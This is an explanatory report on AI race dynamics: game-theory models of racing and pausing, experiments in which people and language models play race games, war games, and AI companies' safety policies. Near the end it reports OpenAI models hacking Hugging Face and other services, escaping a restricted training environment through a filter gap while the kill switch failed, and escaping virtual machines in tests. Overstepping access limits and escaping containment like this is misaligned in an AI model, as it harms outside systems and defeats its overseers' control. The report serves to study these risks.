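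During the lag, a firm can race while its rival still believes it is pacing. The firm's lead in capability grows by 1 − g for every unit of time the racing goes unnoticed. Once the rival finds out, it can race too, but no faster than the firm that cheated, so the lead is permanent. A longer lag allows a larger lead and makes cheating more tempting.

In the example above, with a constant hazard of 0.9, the formula gives about 0.61 units of time as the longest lag that pacing can survive, where one unit is the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. If the hazard is 0.7, the limit falls to about 0.20. At a hazard of 1 or more, pacing can survive any lag, because even a secret lead is not worth the danger. But any lag makes joint racing a possible outcome at every hazard, at least under a weaker definition of equilibrium that does not test how firms would act after unexpected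 moves.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal progress before deployment, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR track their internal research, which would shorten the lag.

Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, examines monitoring more closely and also considers trust. It quotes two executives at Davos in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

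In this model a firm that stops can never restart, and the danger comes only from pushing the frontier forward, so it ends once both firms stop. When one firm stops, the other learns of it after a random delay. If the delay is long on average, a firm that stops first falls behind and remains in danger while its unaware rival keeps racing. It can then be an equilibrium for both firms to race forever. If the delay is short on average, both firms stop in finite time, although each would prefer the other to stop first.

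Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a rival may be the kind that never stops, whatever the danger. They define trust as the probability that the rival is not of this kind. Their results fall into three ranges.

- When trust is low, every equilibrium races until disaster.
- When trust is intermediate, the firms may both stop at once or may both race until disaster.
- When trust is high, two firms that are both willing to stop will probably do so. If the odds that the rival is willing to stop are twice the minimum for this range, the chance that they race forever is at most 25 per cent.

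Better monitoring helps a firm that stops first, because its rival learns of the stop sooner and can follow. But it also means that a firm loses less by continuing to race until it has proof that its rival has stopped, and if both firms wait for proof, neither stops.

If each firm in the paper's main example sees only an 8 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop, and the model's unit of time is a year, the outcome depends on how long news of a stop takes to arrive. If it takes more than about 28 months on average, the firms can still agree to stop together. If it takes between about 7 and 28 months, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it takes less than about 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore ruin an agreement that worked without it. Such low trust can be enough for an agreement because safety is so valuable in this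 example, where continued racing would cause a disaster within about a year on average.

Tan also expects monitoring to help only sometimes. If inspections show that a rival is years away from deployment, the leader can wait until its system is safe. If they show that the rival is almost ready, the side behind may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing.

### Why the models disagree

In Tan's model, waiting does not reduce the danger, because the rival deploys instead, with the same chance of disaster. A single deployment settles the contest. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms advance step by step. If the leader slows down, so does the frontier, and the other firm can see this and respond.

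Tan's comparison leaves out the case in which neither state deploys. There is then no prize and no disaster, so each state's payoff is zero. In the earlier example, zero is better than the −10 from leading, which is better than the −40 from following. The states therefore face a trust dilemma, like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range. The size of the disaster now matters too, because raising D from 200 to 400 lowers the payoff from leading to −50 and makes mutual restraint more attractive.

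Tan omits this case on purpose, because the model concerns a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. Tan contrasts it with the prisoner's dilemma model by Abraham and colleagues, which covers the time before the race begins. In that model, restraint is stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. The suicide region thus describes two states that already expect each other to accelerate, and it gives them no reason to expect this.

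The models also differ in how they make the technology more dangerous, with Tan increasing the harm a disaster does and Fudenberg and Koh increasing the rate at which disasters arrive. A higher probability of disaster also causes some delay in Tan's model, because a system that fails brings no prize. If the chance of a safe system falls from 80 to 20 per cent, the value at which a state deploys rises from 12.5 to 50.

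It also matters whether the danger ends when development stops. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a pause lets safety research catch up with existing systems. In the main model of *Racing to Ruin*, stopping removes the danger at once. But Fudenberg and Koh briefly consider a version of that model in which existing systems stay dangerous forever. Each firm then looks only at how much a further advance would add to the danger, so a severe but constant hazard does not stop the race. A higher background risk even prolongs it, because the firms have less of a future to protect.

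AI development has so far looked more like Fudenberg and Koh's race. Companies release one system after another, can study each other's products, and usually catch up within months. Tan's model fits a secret project close to a decisive advantage, where a rival might get no chance to respond. AI development could shift toward Tan's model as a project neared such an advantage.

### Gan's estimate of how much competition speeds up development

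Gan quantifies the difference between what competitors choose separately and what they would choose together. In the model, three AI companies go through a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. Each company uses 5 per cent of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers.

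| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Separate choices, but speed does not help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may delay arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The first row is an assumption. The three companies, the 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios and forecasts of AI development, and Gan describes them as judgements. The model's estimate of how fast safety research reduces the danger is based on another of the group's judgements, that a strict safety regime would cut the risk to about 40 per cent. Gan assumed the 50 per cent research share, then adjusted the value of a head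 start until racing companies would choose that share. The other rows are results of the model and depend on these inputs.

The common rule in the third row sets the research share at whatever level is best for the three companies jointly. It doesn't count losses to the rest of the world or any benefits customers would miss by waiting.

#### The hurdle for one more month of delay

A company that slows down arrives later, but with more safety knowledge. Gan defines the value of a month, M, as the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard, H, which is the total danger over the whole period. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75 per cent chance corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

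Under a common rule, all the companies wait together, so their relative positions don't change. The only downside is that the rewards come a month later. They therefore accept the delay if M is at least r, the monthly discount rate.

A racing company weighs the month differently. If one of N companies waits, only its own part of the danger falls, by M/N. It loses r because its rewards come later, and it also loses some of its chance of winning the prize. If k measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds and w is the prize's share of everything the companies have at stake, this second loss is k(N − 1)w/N. Setting the benefit against the two costs and multiplying by N gives the racing company's hurdle:

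M ≥ Nr + k(N − 1)w

With three companies, a discount rate of 0.25 per cent a month, k = 0.075 and w = 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3 per cent a month, 33 times the common rule's 0.25 per cent. This value of k means a company a year ahead of a rival has 2.5 times that rival's chance of winning.

Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of the hurdle. Another 0.50 points arise because a company doesn't count the safety its waiting gives its two competitors. The contest for the prize accounts for the remaining 7.5 points.

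These shares do not carry over directly to the chance of catastrophe, because there the split depends on which change comes first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the improvement a common rule would bring. If the companies first count all the hazard their own research creates, the chance falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 per cent of the improvement. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest accounts for 65 per cent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times as much weight to every gain from speed, including the prize.

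The contest's importance also depends on how dangerous the technology is. When Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the common rule lowers that chance to about 4 per cent. The contest's average share of the improvement falls to 44 per cent, so uncounted hazard becomes the larger cause.

These results all require that a month of delay makes the companies safer. If safety research produced no new knowledge, a slower takeoff would only add months of exposure, and neither racing companies nor companies under a common rule would slow down. When safety research becomes more productive, racing companies lose part of the benefit by going faster.

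#### More companies, and one that holds back

If the value of a head start stays the same, the hurdle rises from 5.0 per cent a month for two companies to 8.3 for three and 10.6 for four. Two companies spend 11 per cent of their computing power on capability research and face a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe, while four spend 95 per cent, the most the model allows, and face an 81 per cent chance. When Gan lets each new company add danger of its own, a company may do less research as others enter, but the total risk still rises in the cases calculated, up to five companies.

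Gan also tests what happens when one of the three companies slows down on its own and the others respond in their own interest.

| Research share of the company that holds back | Its rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three held back equally | Part of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

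A company that almost stops its capability research lowers everyone's risk from 75 to 57 per cent. Its rivals slow down from 50 to 35 per cent but continue to race each other. The company gives up nearly all its chance of the prize for about a quarter of the safety that a common rule would bring. Rivals may even speed up. Gan finds that, for small changes, they do so if the prize is small compared with what each company keeps regardless of who wins.

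A voluntary agreement on speed would have the same difficulty. Once all three had slowed to the coordinated pace, each would gain by speeding up again. An agreement that covers only safety audits, such as the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026, does not change the hurdle.

### From companies to states

Gan's players are companies, and the figures for months and probabilities are not estimates for the United States and China. But the two forces behind those figures also apply to governments. A government that slows down protects foreigners too but gets little credit for it, and it may lose a contest it badly wants to win.

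The stakes are different for states, however. In Gan's main case, half of the value at stake goes to the winner, and a company that loses the race still has a business. A state that expects defeat to end in subjection would put the winner's share much closer to the whole. If Gan's formula applied to two states with the same discount rate and the same value for a head start, the safety benefit they required for each month of delay would be about 4.3 per cent when half of what they valued depended on winning, and 8.0 per cent when all of it did.

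Governments also have reasons to be more careful than companies. A company in these models can lose only its future profits, while a government is responsible for its citizens' lives and so counts far more of the harm a disaster would do. Fudenberg and Koh observe that players that count more of the harm find pacing easier to sustain.

A government could impose a common rule on its companies, but nobody can impose one on great powers. Each side would have to prefer keeping an agreement to breaking it, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing. Secrecy is also a greater obstacle between governments. Companies have to release products to earn money, and their rivals can then test them, whereas an army may never show anyone its best system. If the lag before discovery is very long, pacing can survive only when the hazard is close to or above the higher of the two cutoffs, where even a secret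 lead would not be worth the danger. Both governments would also have to believe that the hazard was that high.

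## How people and language models behave in simulated races

The race models assume that each side chooses its best response to the other. Researchers have tested this assumption by having people, and later language models, play simplified races for points. Others have run war games in which students, experts and former officials play governments and AI companies.

### An experiment with paired players

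In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han turned the race from *To regulate or not* into an online game. Two participants each ran an imaginary company. In every round, each participant chose between Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Neither saw the other's choice until both had decided. Unsafe development also earned more points per round, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe.

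The race lasted at least five rounds. From then on it had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew which round would be the last. The player who had moved further won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each.

A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of a setback. The loser faced no such risk.

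Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected players' general attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice among six gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time, and their choice of gamble was not significantly related to how they raced.

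The researchers added the 10 per cent group only after seeing that players were not behaving as the original model predicted. Its members chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. This difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison of averages but not in the main regression. The lower risk may not be the only reason for it, because the group also played months later than the others and 69 per cent of its members were South African, against 23 and 43 per cent in the other two.

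### How the players compared with the theory

The table gives the points a player could expect from always choosing the same way, under formulas from the experiment's supplementary material.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Both always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5.4 | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 5.4 | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 6.8 |

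At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones. At 60 and 90 per cent, the players face a trust dilemma.

Players can also change their behaviour during the race, which makes mutual safety harder to maintain. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe once finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, that single choice carries a setback risk of only 10 per cent, even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent.

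Fernández Domingos and Han analysed four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that open with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. When the risk of a setback is 10 or 60 per cent, players choose Unsafe almost every time in every equilibrium. At 90 per cent, the only equilibrium is to open with Safe and then copy the rival. One reason is that losing on purpose is better than winning at that level of risk, and a player who stays half a step behind an Unsafe rival can never suffer a setback.

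In the main version of the researchers' evolutionary model, where successful strategies spread, players choose Unsafe about 99 per cent of the time at the lowest maximum risk, 98 per cent at the middle one and 2 per cent at the highest. People chose it 64, 56 and 56 per cent of the time. They were more careful than the model predicts when the risk was low or moderate, and far less careful when it was high. A winner in the 90 per cent group who chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time had about an even chance of losing everything. The model comes close to the human results only when it includes a good deal of random behaviour.

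### Reacting to the rival

The data supported neither hypothesis, so Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. These findings are exploratory and more likely to be due to chance, because the researchers chose what to look for after seeing the data.

The main regression covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The strongest predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's last move. The odds of choosing Unsafe, meaning the chance of choosing Unsafe divided by the chance of choosing Safe, were 1.8 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe (a log-odds coefficient of 0.607). A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe 50 per cent of the time would do so about 65 per cent of the time.

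That figure applies to players who had themselves just chosen Safe. For those who had just chosen Unsafe, the multiple is about 2.7, though the difference could be due to chance. Copying a rival in this way makes sense in the game because, at a maximum risk of 60 per cent, a player facing a rival who always chooses Unsafe can expect 27.2 points from doing the same and only 5.4 from staying Safe.

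Being behind was also associated with more Unsafe play, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, being one step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant if the regression leaves out each player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. When the regression treats all these situations alike, race position has no significant effect.

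It is also hard to tell whether players choose Unsafe because they are ahead or out of habit, since Unsafe moves put players ahead. Winners chose Unsafe more often than losers did, but this does not mean that leading made them reckless.

The result about the rival's last move also depends on the method. The researchers originally planned a different regression, which allows each pair to have its own general level of Unsafe play. In that regression, the best predictor is the player's own last move, and players who had just chosen Unsafe were less likely to choose it again. The odds of playing Unsafe are only about a third higher after an Unsafe move by the rival, which falls just short of statistical significance. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading either set of figures as cause and effect, because every choice depends on the whole history of the race.

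The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it can suggest how people respond to a competitor's actions, but it cannot show that competition made them less safe than they would have been alone.

The prize of 100 points was worth £2. Participants earned another £2 for taking part and could earn at most £5 in bonuses. A person may gamble with £2 for fun, but a government facing the possible destruction of its country might be much more careful, or more reckless if it expected defeat to be just as bad.

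The risk in the experiment also fell only on whoever took it, so the results cannot show whether a shared danger restrains competitors. The models by Tan and by Fudenberg and Koh differ on this question.

### Language models in the same race

A builder might ask an AI system how fast to develop the next one, or let it make some of those decisions. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) tested seven language models in the same game, with each model playing against a copy of itself, and compared 60 player histories per model with 340 from the human experiment.

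Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 per cent, Claude Opus 5 33 per cent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 per cent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. The researchers also give rates at each level of risk for five of the models. These are shown here with the human rates from the second round on.

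| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

GPT-5-nano was careful at every level of risk. The Gemini models took fewer risks as the maximum risk rose, but still chose Unsafe more than half the time when it was 90 per cent. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe in nearly every decision when the risk was low and in almost none when it was high. Of the constant strategies in the earlier table, that pattern gives the two players the highest combined payoff. Claude Opus 5 avoided a dangerous race, but it was playing a copy of itself, so the result does not show what it would do against a reckless rival.

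People differed from one another far more than copies of the same model did. A computer program sorted the histories into eleven common patterns of play, all of which occurred among the human players. Three patterns covered 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's histories, and two covered all of Claude Opus 5's. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people, but about half of its histories fitted none of the patterns.

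Players with similar averages can also react differently. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next move and measured how much it relied on each piece of information. The rival's last move accounted for 48 per cent of the weight for people, 51 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and only 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. But even for people, the predictions were only slightly better than guessing.

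If two governments relied on AI advisers, the danger of their race could therefore depend on which models they used, and also on the instructions those models received. When the prompt described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, the rate of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In the human experiment, a player's measured attitude to risk made almost no difference. A hawkish official could get a hawkish recommendation by changing a description in the prompt, even if the danger stayed the same.

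Some of this behaviour may come from the wording of the game. Pham and colleagues tested whether a separate small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22 per cent of those about how a move would change the state of the race and 17 per cent of those about expected payoffs. They then replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and tried several background stories. The story changed the rate of Unsafe choices by up to 34 percentage points when P stood for safe, but had no effect when Q did.

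The seven models in the main comparison did not take this test, and stronger models might do much better. Most of the seven are small, cheap versions of their makers' products, so their mistakes are weak evidence of how well the best system available to a government would perform. But the test shows that a model can produce plausible moves without keeping track of the race, and someone taking its advice might not notice.

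The researchers also ran races with three to five players, using only the two GPT models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16 per cent of decisions with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 per cent. Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so we can't tell from these figures whether more competitors make a race more dangerous.

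### War games about AI races

Players in war games can negotiate, spy, break promises or attack, rather than only choose between Safe and Unsafe. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, played between 2020 and 2024.

The game usually has 8 to 12 players in four teams. One team represents the American government, one the Chinese government, and two represent technology companies. A turn covers two years. Each team divides its research effort among projects, some of which make AI safer. It may also take two other actions that it makes up itself, openly or in secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice. The most advanced AI in the game would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

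When research was public, the company teams almost always raced. They urged governments to take safety seriously, but put most of their own effort into capability and turned to the safety work they had not done only near the end. In almost every session, the facilitator asked any team about to deploy the most advanced AI whether it wanted to delay. No team ever delayed because of safety concerns. Sessions in which the players had agreed to pause at an earlier stage often ended better.

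More than one team often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn. Each then rolled separately to find out whether its system was safe, and one unsafe system meant a bad outcome for everyone. For example, if two systems each had an 80 per cent chance of being safe, both would be safe only 64 per cent of the time.

In "quite a few" sessions, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Some attacks were cyber operations and others were military, and in a few sessions players used nuclear weapons. The facilitators think the side about to lose felt justified because the winner's AI could threaten its existence. Katzke and Futerman expect the same reaction from a state that sees itself losing. Military conflict never improved the outcome. It destroyed data centres and safety research, and gave the survivors a reason to rush deployment.

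Agreements did not reliably stop the race. In the few sessions where the teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI together, the facilitator privately asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated. Teams also stole each other's research so often that a long lead could vanish on the last turn. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that building up armed forces caused less instability than building up cyber power, possibly because the other teams could see the military buildup.

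The three facilitators came to believe that governments would need to promise each other continued independence, whoever won. Such a promise would lower enmity, but the facilitators do not know how to make it reliable.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator, who decided how the ban affected the risk of war, announced that it had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely.

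All the results of Intelligence Rising depend on judgements like this one. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran the sessions and wrote the study from their own recollections. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions, and they give no counts for most outcomes. They designed the game partly to make people aware of catastrophic risks from AI. The rules set out conditions for victory, and AI advanced faster in the game than the designers expected it to in reality, which left little time for safety work.

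The players were knowledgeable but unrepresentative. In at least 25 sessions, more than half worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Most came from Europe and North America, including those who played Chinese leaders. Their background could have made them more careful than real officials, so their refusal to delay at the end is striking. But they also knew that no one would die from a bad dice roll.

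War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* objects more broadly that most war games that claim to be analytical have too few runs, too many uncontrolled variables and no adequate baseline for comparison. To find out whether racing causes attacks, someone would need to run many sessions that differed only in how close the teams were in the race. Intelligence Rising can show how a race might lead to war, but not how likely that is.

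### Choosing whether to race

Players of Intelligence Rising begin in a race, whereas a later exercise by the research organisation RAND put participants closer to the position of a defensive builder. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions in which participants had to advise the American president after learning that China was starting a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Later in the scenario, an American company announced that it had already reached AGI and asked for the government's support.

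The participants all received the same news but disagreed about what to do. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures.

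These choices are consistent with the comparison of expected losses and with the models' prediction that a race is more dangerous when first place is more valuable. Predd and colleagues did not test either idea directly, because they did not assign beliefs to participants and then compare their choices.

Participants also wanted the government to be able to check what the company and the Chinese programme could really do. Without that ability, officials might rush to match a Chinese project that was going to fail, or support a company that had exaggerated its success.

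RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on a "robot insurgency" describes another exercise in the series, one that began with a worldwide cyberattack by out-of-control AI agents. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. If a defensive system escaped during a race, its builder might at first mistake the damage for an attack by the rival and retaliate against a country that had done nothing.

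## What AI companies have done about safety under competition

The leading AI companies compete for customers and investors, so they have more at stake than people who play race games, who risk only a little money or time. Several of the companies also publish rules for handling dangerous models, so outsiders can see when a company changes a rule and read its reasons. If the race models are right, a company with close rivals should take fewer precautions than it would alone, and it should be more willing to slow down when it has a clear lead or expects its rivals to slow down too. In 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause, which seems to confirm these predictions, but OpenAI paused twice, which seems to contradict them.

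### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic first published its safety rules in September 2023. They set out levels of capability and the safeguards a model would need at each. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

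Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it will do whatever happens from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

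A team in the 2013 race model cuts its precautions for much the same reason. Anthropic, however, was acting on an expectation, since it says no rival had yet put it in this position. It kept its protections against people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons, and promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The change weakened its assurances about much stronger future models, but it does not show that the models Anthropic was already selling became less safe.

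Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons for the new version. Its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials were inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. The federal government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. One company might also be unable to provide some of the safeguards for later models by itself. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

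Even a company with no rivals would face that last obstacle, but it could have kept its promise and waited for security to improve, losing only time and revenue. Competition makes waiting look dangerous as well as expensive.

Regulation may have played a part, because California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, which gives a company a reason to promise only what it is sure it can do. A company also looks better if it blames a broken promise on rivals rather than on cost. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such commitments by AI companies as worthless. If rival companies draw the same conclusion, they will find it harder to agree to slow down, because in Fudenberg and Koh's models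 a company holds back only if it has some trust that the other will.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic replaced its unconditional promise with three conditional ones. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
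| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

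These promises closely match behavior in the race models. A company that delays only while it is ahead uses its lead to work on safety, like the leader in the 2013 model. A company that delays when all its competitors are careful matches their restraint, as players do in a trust dilemma. Anthropic has made no promise to delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless. A single secretive rival might be enough to release Anthropic from its promise to match competitors' restraint, because it would then lack strong evidence that every competitor is careful.

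In a competitive race, Anthropic can argue that its models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already create, which it calls marginal risk analysis. If it relies on this argument when industry-wide risk is high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company must approve the report.

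The argument can be sound for each company and still leave everyone in danger. If each of five companies assumes the other four will continue, each may correctly conclude that stopping alone would make little difference, so none of them will stop.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally as they approach dangerous capabilities, and some cite conditions that depend on competitors. Safety policies can also give companies discretion without mentioning competitors. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject the recommendations.

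Anthropic had revised its policy three more times by 26 May. The Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence until 3 June, still urged the company to return to its earlier position on pausing.

### The Summer 2026 grades

Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the index, published in July. The table shows the overall grades from the previous and latest editions, along with grades in two of the six subjects that make up the latest overall grade. "Existential safety" covers a company's strategy and research for preventing the worst outcomes, including loss of control.

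| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

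Of the eight companies in both editions, four received a lower overall grade in the later edition and only Meta received a higher one, during a period of intense competition. But the experts did not measure how close the companies were to each other, so the grades do not establish that closeness caused the decline.

The companies widely seen as leaders received the best grades. That fits the version of the 2013 model in which each team knows only its own strength and the strongest teams take the most care. But some of the difference in grades may reflect how much each company discloses. The five companies that answered the institute's survey are the five with the highest scores, and a rich company can more easily afford staff to write frameworks and fill in questionnaires.

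The low marks of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek give a supporter of the defensive argument only limited evidence that Chinese developers would be careless even without an American competitor. The American company xAI scored below two of those three, and Mistral, which is French, came last.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. OpenAI explains in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it had reduced their safeguards for the test. The models also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

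OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had "critical" hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the company's own framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

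On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a longer list of measures in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI said it wanted time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring, because safeguards had to stay ahead of the risks. If a monitoring system flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were now expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

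These measures show roughly how large part of the alignment tax is. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models did, and said the security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its most advanced research. OpenAI accepted these burdens, so it was not concerned only with speed.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra reached the critical level. This meant the model could, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it that month as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger safeguards.

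The second pause began soon afterwards. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment after finding a gap in the filter that controlled which internet addresses it could look up. The kill switch failed, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company resumed on 1 October after adding safeguards, and now trains these models without internet access.

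OpenAI also used its strongest models to attack the new defences. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October, reported that the models had found ways to escape from virtual machines and reach the internet. A day earlier, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had announced finding several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. By then training had been running again for three weeks.

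The pauses show that a company in a close race will sometimes stop. This is consistent with the models, which predict only that a company with rivals takes less care than it would without them. In Gan's model, for example, even a racing company accepts a delay if it removes enough danger. A week or two spent closing a hole through which AI systems have just escaped might well remove enough.

The timing also gives the models some support. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the hacking began. If the report is accurate, the company held back on precautions while the danger was hypothetical and took them once it had done damage.

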